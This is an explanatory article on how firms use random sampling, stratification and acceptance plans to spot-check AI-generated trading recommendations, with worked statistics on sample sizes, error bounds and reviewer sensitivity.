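# Random sampling and manual spot-checks of AI-generated trading recommendations

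## What is being checked, and what counts as an error

An AI-generated trading recommendation is advice to buy, sell, hold or change a position, with reasons, that an AI system writes for a client, an adviser or a trader. Firms that use such systems often have qualified people read some of the output. Any such manual review is a spot-check, however the items are chosen. In a random sample, the firm selects items by chance with known probabilities, so it can use the result to estimate the error rate across everything it issued. In a targeted review, somebody picks items that look risky, which finds errors but does not by itself measure how common they are. Before either kind of review, the firm has to decide what reviewers will read and what counts as an error.

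### From data to order

Robo-advisers, platforms that manage portfolios with little human involvement, are older than language models. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how they usually work. The client fills in a questionnaire about finances, goals and risk tolerance, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign a risk category. Each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which software keeps in balance. Because the rules are fixed, two clients with the same answers get the same portfolio, so a reviewer who has tested the rules has tested most of the advice. Reviewers need to read individual outputs from a language model because it generates each text anew from whatever data it receives, and one output can be sound and the next one wrong.

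In 2020, some large firms were building tools that combined a customer's holdings, spending, browsing history and past emails into suggestions for a human broker, who then decided what to propose, according to *AI Applications in the Securities Industry* by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerages. Firms told FINRA that they were wary of letting AI advise retail customers directly. Much of that caution has since gone. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokerage has opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who instruct them in plain English.

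In an invented case, a woman of 63 has $400,000 with a firm, including $60,000 in the shares of one chip maker. She told the firm last year that she would retire in two years and would then need cash for a house. Software gathers the chip maker's latest quarterly filing, the current share price of $125, her holdings and her profile. It puts these into a prompt with the firm's instructions, including a limit of 10% of an account in any single share. The model drafts a recommendation to sell 160 shares, worth $20,000, and move the money into a short-term bond fund. The draft includes three reasons: the chip maker's revenue fell 4% over the year, the holding is 15% of the account against a limit of 10%, and the client will soon need cash. Other software turns the text into two orders.

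Firms differ in whether the client must confirm an order before it is submitted. The Brazilian bank BTG Pactual has a trading assistant that turns requests into orders, and the user validates every order before it goes to market, according to *IA do BTG monta cesta de ações e ajusta carteiras* (2026) in Exame, which belongs to the same group as the bank. Interactive Brokers already let clients have an AI draft instructions for them to review and submit, and in October 2026 it added an option for the AI to submit supported orders without the client approving each one. Robinhood lets customers choose whether to confirm orders, and it also gives the agent a separate account and limits trade size. A client's confirmation is a weak check in any case. The woman in the example sees "sell 160 shares" and taps a button without having the filing open.

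Whether all of this legally counts as a recommendation is a separate question. The law firm Morgan Lewis summarises the usual US test as whether a communication could reasonably be seen as a call to action and would reasonably influence an investor to trade. FINRA counts explicit advice to hold a security as a recommendation, but not a broker's silence about it. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* explains that this 2019 federal rule, which requires brokers to put retail customers' interests first when they recommend something, does not cover a trade in a self-directed account if the broker did not recommend it. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and compares following an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. A reviewer looking for errors can use the ordinary meaning of "recommendation", because a wrong revenue figure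 is an error whether or not the law treats the output as a recommendation.

### What a reviewer can verify

Errors in facts and figures are the easiest to define, since the reviewer can compare the text with its source. If the filing shows that the chip maker's revenue rose 4%, the recommendation has the sign wrong. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026 uses the term "hallucination" for inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Some factual errors are harder to spot than an invented number. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from official company documents, then checked the claims against those documents. One memo, on the retailer Home Depot, lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. To catch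 this error, a reviewer has to search the source for a figure marked as undisclosed. The same memo lists three product lines with combined sales of $153.2 billion in a quarter when the company's total sales were $39.7 billion. The three figures are almost certainly annual, so they may be correct for the year but are wrong for the quarter.

Checking a calculation takes only the inputs and some arithmetic. For example, a reviewer can check whether $60,000 is 15% of the account, whether 160 shares at $125 come to $20,000, and whether selling them brings the holding down to 10%. Software can do this kind of check as well as a person, and can do it on every item.

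Checking whether a recommendation fits the client takes longer, because most of the necessary information is outside the text. The *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, written by staff of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), discusses fit but has no legal force of its own. The staff expect an adviser to understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, understand the client's profile, and consider reasonably available alternatives before concluding that the advice is in that client's interest. The profile includes income, debts, tax status, age, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, among other things. FINRA likewise separates advice that would suit at least some investors from advice that suits the particular customer. A short-term bond fund suits some investors, but it suits the woman of 63 only if she still plans to retire and buy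 the house. If she dropped both plans in the spring, the recommendation may match a client file that is out of date. The SEC staff want firms to have a reasonable basis for believing that their client information is not materially inaccurate, incomplete or outdated, so a reviewer who never questions the file has checked only part of the fit.

*One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that language models acting as financial advisers base their allocations mainly on the client's self-reported risk tolerance and give little weight to the client's capacity to bear a loss. Such advice looks suitable to a reviewer who checks it only against the client's risk score.

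A reviewer may not see an undisclosed conflict of interest from the recommendation alone. Suppose the bond fund belongs to the firm and charges more than a near-identical fund from a competitor. Every figure in the recommendation may be right, so the reviewer also needs to know what the firm earns from the fund, what else was on offer, and what the firm told the client. The SEC staff cite settled cases from 2021 and 2022 in which advisers chose money-market funds that brought revenue-sharing payments and failed to consider available cheaper funds.

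Reviewers can also check whether the reasons support the advice. In the Home Depot memo, the statement that no listed driver declined over the year comes directly after a figure showing that one product line's sales fell by 0.3%. A reader can catch that without opening any source. In the chip maker case, the limit and the need for cash would justify the sale even without the false claim about revenue. The claim is still an error, but a less serious one than it would be if the recommendation had no other reason behind it. Luo and colleagues similarly caution that their count flags memos that need a second look and does not measure how much the mistake matters. A firm that wants to know about harm has to record the seriousness of errors separately.

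The last check is against the firm's own limits on how much of an account may be in one share, which products each class of client may hold, and how large an order may be. Whether a recommendation meets these limits is usually a yes-or-no question. The SEC staff also suggest special procedures for complex or risky products, such as leveraged funds, derivatives and trades on borrowed money. A recommendation made without following such a procedure breaches the firm's rules even if the product turns out to suit the client.

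Reviewers will not be able to judge some claims right or wrong, because a recommendation may refer to an event that the available documents do not cover or a trend that nobody can trace to a source. Luo and colleagues gave checkable claims a separate label, "unverified", when they could not settle them from the documents, and did not count these as errors. In the memos by Claude Code (an AI agent from Anthropic), the documents directly contradicted 1.28% of claims, and another 10.57% stayed unverified. Counting both as errors would give an error rate of nearly 12%. Either definition is defensible for some purpose, but the firm has to choose one and write it down before its reviewers start.

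### Losing trades and sound advice

A trade that loses money does not by itself count as an error. Brett Redfearn, then director of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, said in a 2018 speech quoted by the law firm Carlton Fields that reasonable advice does not mean perfect advice, and that it may fail in hindsight even though it was reasonable at the time. The test under Regulation Best Interest likewise applies at the time of the recommendation.

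The legal rule has a statistical reason. If a type of trade gains 55 times in 100, a system that correctly recommends it every time will still produce losses 45% of the time. A reviewer who counts losses as errors would report a 45% error rate even though the system made no mistakes. The reported rate would also vary with the market, since a month of falling share prices would make nearly every buy recommendation look wrong.

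A recommendation can also turn out well despite an error. Suppose the chip maker's revenue rose, but the model misread the filing, and the share price then fell 20% for an unrelated reason. The client avoided a $4,000 loss on the shares she sold, but the misreading remains, and the next client may get a recommendation that depends entirely on it. Results over many trades are informative, but interpreting them requires statistical analysis of returns. The reviewer should judge a single recommendation by the information the system had, or could have obtained, when it wrote the text.

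### Before release, after release, and every output

When a firm reviews every recommendation before release, a qualified person must approve each one, and any fault the reviewer recognises never reaches the client. Anthropic publishes reference agents for financial firms that work this way. Their drafts are "staged for human sign-off", and Luo and colleagues point out that reliability then depends entirely on an analyst reviewing each output by hand.

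Few firms with high volumes have enough reviewers to read every recommendation before release. A hypothetical firm issues 20,000 recommendations a month, 1,000 on each of 20 trading days. Its reviewers can read 15 a day, or 300 a month, which is 1.5% of the total. Reading everything before release would require about 67 times that capacity. The firm therefore samples after release, and no reviewer reads the other 19,700 recommendations issued each month.

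Unlike a gate, sampling after release finds a fault only once the client has the advice and may have traded on it. The firm can still correct that recommendation, warn the client and look for the cause. But sampling is valuable mainly for what the firm can learn from the 300 recommendations about the other 19,700, and that depends heavily on how it chose the 300.

Review after the event also needs better records. A reviewer who opens Tuesday's recommendation on Friday needs Tuesday's price and client profile, the documents the model received, and the model version that wrote the recommendation. Without these, the reviewer ends up marking the recommendation down for not reflecting news that came out after Tuesday. FINRA's 2026 guidance mentions logs of prompts and outputs, and a record of which model version was in use and when. Hiding the trade's result from the reviewer would also help.

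Automated monitoring is software that examines every output, or the stream of outputs as a whole, and it can run before or after release. It may be a fixed rule that blocks any order taking a holding above 10% of the account, or a statistical alarm that goes off when the number of sell recommendations doubles overnight. It may also be an AI judge, a second language model that marks the first one's outputs as acceptable or not. At the largest volumes, only automated monitoring can examine every item. Robinhood puts the activity of AI agents on its platform at nearly 30 million transactions a day.

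### The unit of review

The same AI system can have different error rates depending on whether the firm counts claims, recommendations or clients, and on how the mistakes cluster. Suppose the invented firm announces that 1% of its AI output is wrong, meaning 1% of claims. Suppose also that each recommendation contains ten checkable claims, so the month's 20,000 recommendations contain 200,000 claims, of which 2,000 are false. If each false claim is in a different recommendation, 2,000 recommendations are faulty, or 10%. If each faulty recommendation contains five false claims, only 400 are faulty, or 2%. With 5,000 clients who each receive four recommendations a month, the 2,000 faulty recommendations could reach as many as 2,000 clients, or 40%.

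Real data also show that the error rate depends on whether claims or memos are counted. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the documents contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims, depending on the system, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The ranking of the systems changed too, since Codex, OpenAI's agent, had the highest rate of contradicted claims but the lowest rate of memos containing one.

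The link between the two rates is simple if errors strike independently. With *n* claims in a text and a probability *p* that any one of them is wrong, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Codex's memos averaged 63.2 claims, and 1.77% of its claims were wrong. The formula then gives about 68% of memos with an error, where the actual share was 37%. Its errors came in clumps, about three to each faulty memo. Luo and colleagues decline to use the formula for prediction for just this reason, and a firm cannot use it to convert a claim-level rate into a recommendation-level rate either. It has to count at the level it cares about. (The memos contained no advice to buy or sell, so the percentages themselves carry over to trading recommendations only loosely, as evidence about the reasons that such a recommendation might give.)

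Checking individual claims suits engineers who want to know which part of a system misreads filings. Checking each recommendation makes more sense for a client who acts on the advice as a whole, and FINRA's suitability rule for brokers also applies to each recommendation. However, a broker who knows the client's whole portfolio and has the client's agreement may judge a recommendation by how it fits with the rest. Some faults are visible only in the whole client file. Under Regulation Best Interest, a series of trades can be excessive even if each one, viewed alone, was in the customer's interest, and a reviewer who reads single recommendations will pass them all.

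For the firm with 20,000 recommendations a month, the natural unit to check is one recommendation together with its reasons. This unit is faulty if it contains at least one error of the kinds described above, and it counts once no matter how many errors it contains. The error rate is the share of the month's recommendations that are faulty. At a rate of 1%, 200 recommendations are faulty, and a random sample of 300 would contain three of them on average.

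## How many recommendations to check

Even at an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 recommendations has about a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. How much that matters depends on what the firm wants from the sample. It may want to catch at least one example of a fault so that somebody can look for the cause, to state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit, or to estimate the rate itself, perhaps to compare two versions of a model. Depending on the aim, the firm may need to review anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand recommendations.

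The arithmetic is simplest when a firm randomly selects recommendations to review, sets the number of reviews in advance and has reviewers who recognise every fault, so this section starts with that case.

### Finding at least one error

If a share *p* of all recommendations is faulty, a recommendation picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. A sample of *n* contains only sound ones with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so it contains at least one faulty one with probability

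1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This formula was unreliable for claims within a memo because the errors clustered. Here, sampling recommendations at random makes the draws independent, no matter how the faulty ones are spread over the month.

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 recommendations has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty one. If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 recommendations, or 20 a month, the chance drops to 26%, so reviewers who check 300 a month would miss the fault in about three months out of four. A 95% chance of catching it requires 2,995 reviews, the smallest *n* for which 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> is below 0.05.

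That figure is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that each item is put back before the next draw. Reviewers don't read the same recommendation twice, so each sound one they read raises the share of faulty ones among those left. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For 20 faulty items among 20,000, it gives about 2,780 reviews, which is only 7% fewer even though the firm would be reading 14% of its output. At 300 reviews a month, the firm would need about ten months to complete them, and by then around 200 recommendations with the fault would have gone out.

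The formula uses the number of affected recommendations, even if they all share one cause. *Managing the AI Content Explosion in Financial Services* (Hoyle, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool that copies a wrong fund-performance figure into 40 client emails. Hoyle works for a vendor of surveillance software, but the example is plausible. If 40 of the month's 20,000 recommendations contain the figure, a sample of 300 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who traces the figure to its source then finds all 40. An error that affects only one client's recommendation has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample.

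### Bounding the error rate

Suppose the reviewers read 300 recommendations and find nothing wrong. The error rate may still be above zero, since a system with few errors often produces clean samples. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a firm reviews a random 300 of a month's 20,000 recommendations and finds no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 0.99%, or 199 faulty recommendations. The hypergeometric version gives 197, all among the 19,700 that nobody read. The 95% means that, over the long run, a firm that computes this bound every month will get one below the true rate in at most one month in twenty.

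Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is accurate enough for planning. It gives 3% for 100 clean reviews, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000.

| Error rate to rule out | Faulty items a month at that rate | Clean reviews needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 |
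| 2% | 400 | 149 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

Most of these sample sizes also appear in a planning table in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026). The paper studies filters that select documents for review. An auditor samples the discarded documents to bound the number of relevant ones among them, and the same mathematics applies to faulty recommendations. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also gives a sample size of about 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, with the caution that this is "not a recommended universal sample size".

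The number of recommendations to check depends on the error limit the firm chooses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a separate maximum for each kind of critical error. A firm might accept wrong figures in up to 2% of recommendations, which requires 149 reviews with no such error, but unsuitable leveraged products in no more than 0.1%, which requires 2,995. The stricter limit on the rarer, more serious error then determines how many recommendations the firm has to review.

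Choosing items more cleverly cannot reduce the checking much if the firm knows nothing about where the faults are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit that holds even for an auditor who picks each item based on everything found so far. To rule out 200 faulty items among 20,000 with 95% confidence, and to succeed at least 95% of the time when there are none, an auditor must read at least 90 items on average. A plain random sample requires about 296, roughly three times as many. With any method, the auditor must read more items as the tolerated number of faults shrinks.

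When the sample does contain errors, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing that many errors or fewer. For a sample of 300, the upper bound is 0.99% with no errors, 1.57% with one, 2.08% with two and 2.56% with three. So a firm that finds three errors and reports an error rate of 1% cannot rule out a true rate of 2.5%.

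All of this depends on drawing the sample at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what partial checking establishes without any assumption about how the items were selected. If reviewers check 300 of 20,000 items and find no errors, the overall error rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 98.5%, since every unchecked item might be wrong. In an example from *Sampling Methodologies*, a 2020 handbook by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, examiners use their judgement to pick 24 of 100 loans, including all four in the riskiest categories, and find five with the wrong accounting status. They may report those five loans but may not conclude that 21% of the portfolio has the wrong status.

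### Estimating the error rate

An estimate needs a margin on both sides. For a random sample, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a margin of *d* requires

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

If the true rate of faulty recommendations is about 3%, the hypothetical firm needs about 1,120 reviews to estimate it to within one percentage point, or 1,060 after correcting for the finite population. Reviewing that many would take the firm almost four months. If it reviews 300 recommendations and finds nine faulty, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1.4% to 5.6%.

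Comparing two versions of a model requires an even larger sample. The firm has to review roughly 3,800 recommendations from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one. A drop from nine errors in March to six in April is not good evidence of improvement.

The required number also depends on a guess at *p*, which the firm does not know yet. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a guarantee that needs no guess, but for a margin of one percentage point it requires about 18,400 reviews, nearly the whole month's output. The guarantee has to cover error rates near 50%, where samples vary most, and they describe it as conservative. A firm is better off estimating *p* from an earlier sample and recalculating later.

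Sampling of this kind works on AI output when the draw is random. Choi and colleagues took exam questions with known answers, hid the marks, and estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from small samples, repeating the process 5,000 times. The true accuracy was 80.54%. The estimates showed almost no systematic error, and with 200 marked answers they were typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. The samples included high- and low-confidence answers in proportion to their numbers, which made the estimates a little more precise than those from a simple random sample. Exam answers are much easier to mark than trading advice, so the experiment supports the sampling theory but did not test how well people can judge each recommendation.

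### Why "check 5%" is a poor rule

The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, although many firms set the size of a review as a percentage. The fraction sampled affects precision only through the finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of recommendations checked and *N* is the number issued. For a sample of 300 out of 20,000, that factor is 0.985, which reduces the margin of error by less than 1%.

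The table compares a 5% check with a fixed sample of 300 at three volumes of recommendations. It shows how many may be faulty, at 95% confidence, if the reviewers find no faulty ones.

| Recommendations a month | Reviews under "check 5%" | Possible faulty items | Possible faulty items after 300 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 56 (5.6%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 58 (0.29%) | 197 (0.99%) |
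| 200,000 | 10,000 | 58 (0.03%) | 1,985 (0.99%) |

A 5% check limits the number of hidden faulty items to just under 60 at any volume, but lets the rate vary by a factor of nearly 200. The small firm learns very little from its 50 reviews, while the large one may be reading far more than it needs at 10,000 recommendations a month. A fixed sample size holds the rate steady, but the possible number of affected clients grows with the business. A firm should therefore fix the number of reviews if it cares about the rate, but has a reason to increase it with volume if it cares about the total number of people harmed.

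Hoyle describes a compliance team that checked 10% of its 500 emails a month and now faces 2,000, and argues that firms whose supervision was designed before AI are undersampling. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the team reviews 50 of 500 emails and finds no faults, up to 27 of the 500 (5.4%) could still be faulty. If it still reviews only 50 of 2,000 and finds no faults, up to 114 could be faulty. That rate is only slightly higher, at 5.7%, but the number of emails is about four times as large. The old sample was already weak, and the extra volume exposes more clients to that weakness.

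### Acceptance plans and the cost of zero tolerance

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. An acceptance plan sets a sample size and an acceptance number. The inspector tests a sample of that size and rejects the batch if the number of faulty items exceeds the acceptance number. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that an audit that passes only if the sample has no faulty items is the classical plan with an acceptance number of zero. For a trading system, rejection might mean that the firm suspends the model or has people read every recommendation until it finds the cause.

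Auditors do much the same in attribute sampling, where each item either has a defined fault or does not. They choose a tolerable error rate and a confidence level, which together determine the sample size. The OCC handbook has bank examiners set the expected number of exceptions (faulty items) to zero, which gives the smallest sample that can support the conclusion that the true error rate is below the tolerable one. Examiners may draw that conclusion if they find no exceptions. If they find any, they look up the higher bound on the error rate in a table. The handbook also explains that expecting no exceptions in the sample does not mean believing that the population has none.

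A zero-tolerance plan protects clients well, since a system with 1% errors passes a 300-item test only 5% of the time. But it also fails many systems that meet the limit. A system with 0.5% errors, half the limit, fails about 78% of the time, and one with 0.1% fails 26% of the time. To pass in 95% of months, a system would need an error rate below 0.017%, or about three faulty recommendations in 20,000.

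A firm that treats every failure as an emergency will soon be investigating almost every month, and its managers will be tempted to explain away the single error that turned up. It can avoid this by allowing some errors in a larger sample. A plan with 773 reviews that allows up to three errors gives the same protection against a system with 1% errors. A system with 0.1% errors fails this plan less than 1% of the time, but one with 0.5% errors still fails 54% of the time. Reducing that 54% to about 10% takes roughly 2,600 reviews, because 0.5% is too close to the 1% limit to distinguish reliably with a small sample.

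### Recommendations that share a cause

Opening a client's file takes time, so a firm may prefer to pick 60 clients at random and read the five most recent recommendations for each. This still gives 300 reviews, but a client's five recommendations rest on the same risk score, holdings and possibly outdated retirement date. If one recommendation is faulty, the other four are more likely to be faulty too, so reading them adds less information than reading recommendations for other clients.

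Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same group. With five items per group and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 300 reviews then give about as much information as 300/2.2, or 136, independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after a clean result rises from 1% to about 2.2%. If the five recommendations in each group were always all correct or all wrong, the firm would have 60 effective reviews and a bound of 4.9%. A firm can estimate its own correlation from past reviews if they contain enough errors.

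In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that generate mathematics problems with answers. Experts checked 209 of the problems and found no errors. If the problems are treated as independent, this gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But they came from only 149 programs, and a mistake in one program could affect every problem it generates. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%, and *VeRA* reports both figures.

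A firm that draws its 300 recommendations at random from the full month's list avoids the first problem. Its bound for that month is valid even if the faults are heavily clustered, because the draw does not depend on where they are. But shared causes still matter when the firm uses the result to predict next month. Suppose every recommendation in June relied on the same correct price feed. A clean June sample then tests that feed only once, under June's conditions, so it provides much less evidence about July than 300 independent reviews would.

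### Looking at results as they come in

The bounds so far assume that the firm chose the sample size beforehand. Reviewers who read 15 recommendations a day produce a running total, and they may be tempted to stop when it looks good or continue when it does not, but doing either weakens the guarantee.

Suppose a firm wants to announce an error rate below 1%, but the true rate is exactly 1%. It plans a test of 299 reviews, which allows no errors, and fails because it finds one. A manager then notices that the firm could also pass with one error in 473 reviews, two in 628 or three in 773. Each of these is a valid 95% test if the firm chooses it in advance. If the firm instead keeps adding reviews until it passes one of the four tests, the probability of a false pass rises from 5% to nearly 11%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and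 colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the problem, in which someone runs two independent tests, each with a 5% chance of error, and reports the more favourable one, which raises the chance of error to 9.75%.

Sequential methods let a firm look at its results repeatedly, but they require a larger sample by a known amount. With error spending, the firm decides beforehand when it will look and divides the 5% error allowance among those looks. If it plans ten looks with equal shares, each must meet a 99.5% standard, and the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a 1% rate rises from 299 to 528. A confidence sequence instead gives a running bound that stays valid however often anyone looks, but is wider at any given sample size than a bound calculated once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention both methods and insist that the firm build them into its plan before seeing any results.

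If reviewers find two errors and an engineer rewrites the prompt to prevent them, the firm needs a fresh sample to test whether the new system is better. The old sample cannot show this, because the engineer designed the change around the errors in it.

Using reviews to choose among several settings creates a similar difficulty. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses it for rules that decide which AI answers go out without human review. Experts mark a set of pilot answers, and the method tests all the candidate rules on those marks at once to keep the chance of picking a rule that exceeds the organisation's error limit below a stated figure. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of all errors that escape review. Its method decides round by round which AI decisions to audit, using a confidence score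 for each. The invented firm's random sample of 1.5% leaves an expected 98.5% of errors unreviewed.

### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss some of the faults they read. If they mark a share *s* of faulty items as faulty (their sensitivity), the chance of finding a fault is the same as if the error rate were *s* × *p* instead of *p*. If 1 in 1,000 items is faulty, a reviewer who catches 70% of faulty items has a 19% chance of finding at least one in 300 reviews, compared with 26% for a reviewer who catches them all.

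The upper bound needs a matching correction. A clean sample of 300 shows that the rate of *recognised* faults is below 1%, so the true rate may be as high as 1% divided by 0.7, or 1.4%. That is about 280 recommendations a month instead of 200. To restore the 1% bound, the firm needs 427 clean reviews. If the 300 clean reviews also come from only 60 clients, with five related recommendations each, the two corrections multiply and the bound rises from 2.2% to 3.1%, or more than 600 recommendations a month.

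Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive this division by sensitivity and show that false alarms cannot make the resulting bound too low, because they only add to the count of marked items. But false alarms do inflate an estimate of the error rate. Suppose 1% of recommendations are faulty, and the reviewer catches 70% of them but also wrongly marks 2% of the sound ones. Out of 300 recommendations, the reviewer would mark about eight, only two of them faulty, and the firm would report an error rate of 2.7%.

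If the firm knows the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, it can subtract the false-alarm rate from the share marked and divide the result by the difference between the two rates. In this example, (2.68% − 2%)/(70% − 2%) gives the true rate of 1%. Choi and colleagues use this correction for AI judges, and it also works for people. But the division magnifies chance variation. With 300 reviews, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way, so it is of little use. It takes less work to have a second, more careful reviewer check the eight marked items and discard the false alarms.

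A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether any of these corrections is small. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 99% of the time but catches no errors. Choi and colleagues warn of the same problem with AI judges that accept most answers.

The sensitivity figure also has to fit the faults that the system produces. A firm might plant arithmetic mistakes, find that its reviewers catch 70% of them, and divide by 0.7 from then on. But if the reviewers never see what the firm earns from the funds it recommends, they may catch almost no undisclosed conflicts of interest. In that case, even a clean review of all 20,000 recommendations would put no useful limit on how common those conflicts are. For this reason, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a minimum sensitivity that holds for every faulty item.

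## Which recommendations to check, and when

Suppose a firm has 20,000 recommendations a month and its reviewers can read 300 of them. Of the 20,000, 1,000 concern options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. If 10% of the options recommendations and 1% of the other 19,000 contain an error, there are 100 faulty recommendations on options and 190 on everything else, for an overall error rate of 1.45%. The firm does not know these error figures, but they let us compare ways of choosing which 300 to read.

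### Drawing from one list

For a simple random sample, software numbers every recommendation issued in the month and picks 300 at random. Each recommendation has the same 1.5% chance of selection, so the sample's error rate estimates the month's error rate without adjustment. Here the sample contains 4.35 faulty recommendations on average, and the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of 0.69 percentage points.

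The list from which the sample is drawn has to be complete. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, told auditors in an earlier version of its audit-sampling standard to give every item a chance of being selected, ideally across the entire period under audit. If the firm's log leaves out recommendations sent through its mobile app, a sample from that log provides no evidence about them.

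Picking recommendations by eye is not random selection. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, an accountancy body's guide to the international standard, classes haphazard selection and block selection (taking a run of consecutive items) as non-statistical. Researchers have found that people who try to pick haphazardly still favour some items without noticing. Systematic selection, such as taking every 66th recommendation after a random start, is statistical, but anyone who learns the starting point can work out the rest.

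The main drawback of a single list is that few recommendations from small groups get checked. A simple random sample of 300 contains only about 15 recommendations on options, and in 22% of months none of those are faulty. Even if the firm analyzes those 15 separately, its estimate of the error rate for options has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

### Separate samples for separate groups

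In stratified sampling, the firm divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It must define the groups by something it knows before anyone reads the text, such as the product, the type of client or the model version. If the firm reads 150 recommendations on options and 150 others, it finds 15 faulty ones in the first group and 1.5 in the second on average. That is nearly four times as many as in the simple random sample, and the margin of error on the rate for options shrinks to about five percentage points.

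The firm cannot simply divide 16.5 errors by 300 reviews, because the result, 5.5%, is almost four times the true rate. Each recommendation on options had a 15% chance of selection, and each of the others had a chance of only 0.79%. The remedy is to weight every reviewed item by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *N* is the number of recommendations issued, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if reviewed item *i* is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is its probability of selection. The formula is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each reviewed recommendation on options represents 6.7 recommendations and each of the others represents 126.7, so the 15 errors among options count as 100 and the 1.5 errors among the others count as 190. The estimated total is 290 errors in 20,000 recommendations, or 1.45%.

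The same correction would have changed the result in the OCC's loan example, where examiners checked 24 loans and found five with the wrong status. They found one error in the ten they checked from 50 overdue loans, none in the ten they checked from 46 loans in the next category, and errors in all four of the riskiest loans. If they had drawn each group of ten at random, the weighted estimate of the error rate would have been 9%, instead of the 21% found in the sample.

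Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still less precise than one from a simple random sample. With two groups of 150, its standard error is 0.78 percentage points rather than 0.69, because only half the reviews cover the 95% of output that is not about options. Each error found in that 95% counts as nearly 127 errors in the estimate. If reviewers find 15 errors on options and one elsewhere, the estimated error rate is 1.13%, and a second error elsewhere raises it to 1.77%.

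To get the most precise overall estimate, a firm can use Neyman allocation, which divides the reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation:

*n*<sub>*h*</sub> = *n* × *N*<sub>*h*</sub>*S*<sub>*h*</sub> / Σ *N*<sub>*j*</sub>*S*<sub>*j*</sub>

For a group with error rate *p*, the standard deviation *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.30 for options and about 0.10 for the rest. The formula assigns about 41 reviews to options and 259 to the rest, which lowers the standard error to 0.63 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 357 reviews to reach the same standard error.

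That gain depends on knowing the error rates beforehand. If the firm first reads 30 recommendations from each group as a pilot, it has a 74% chance of finding no errors outside options. In that case, it would estimate the standard deviation there as zero and, following the formula, assign all the remaining reviews to options. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot made Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split.

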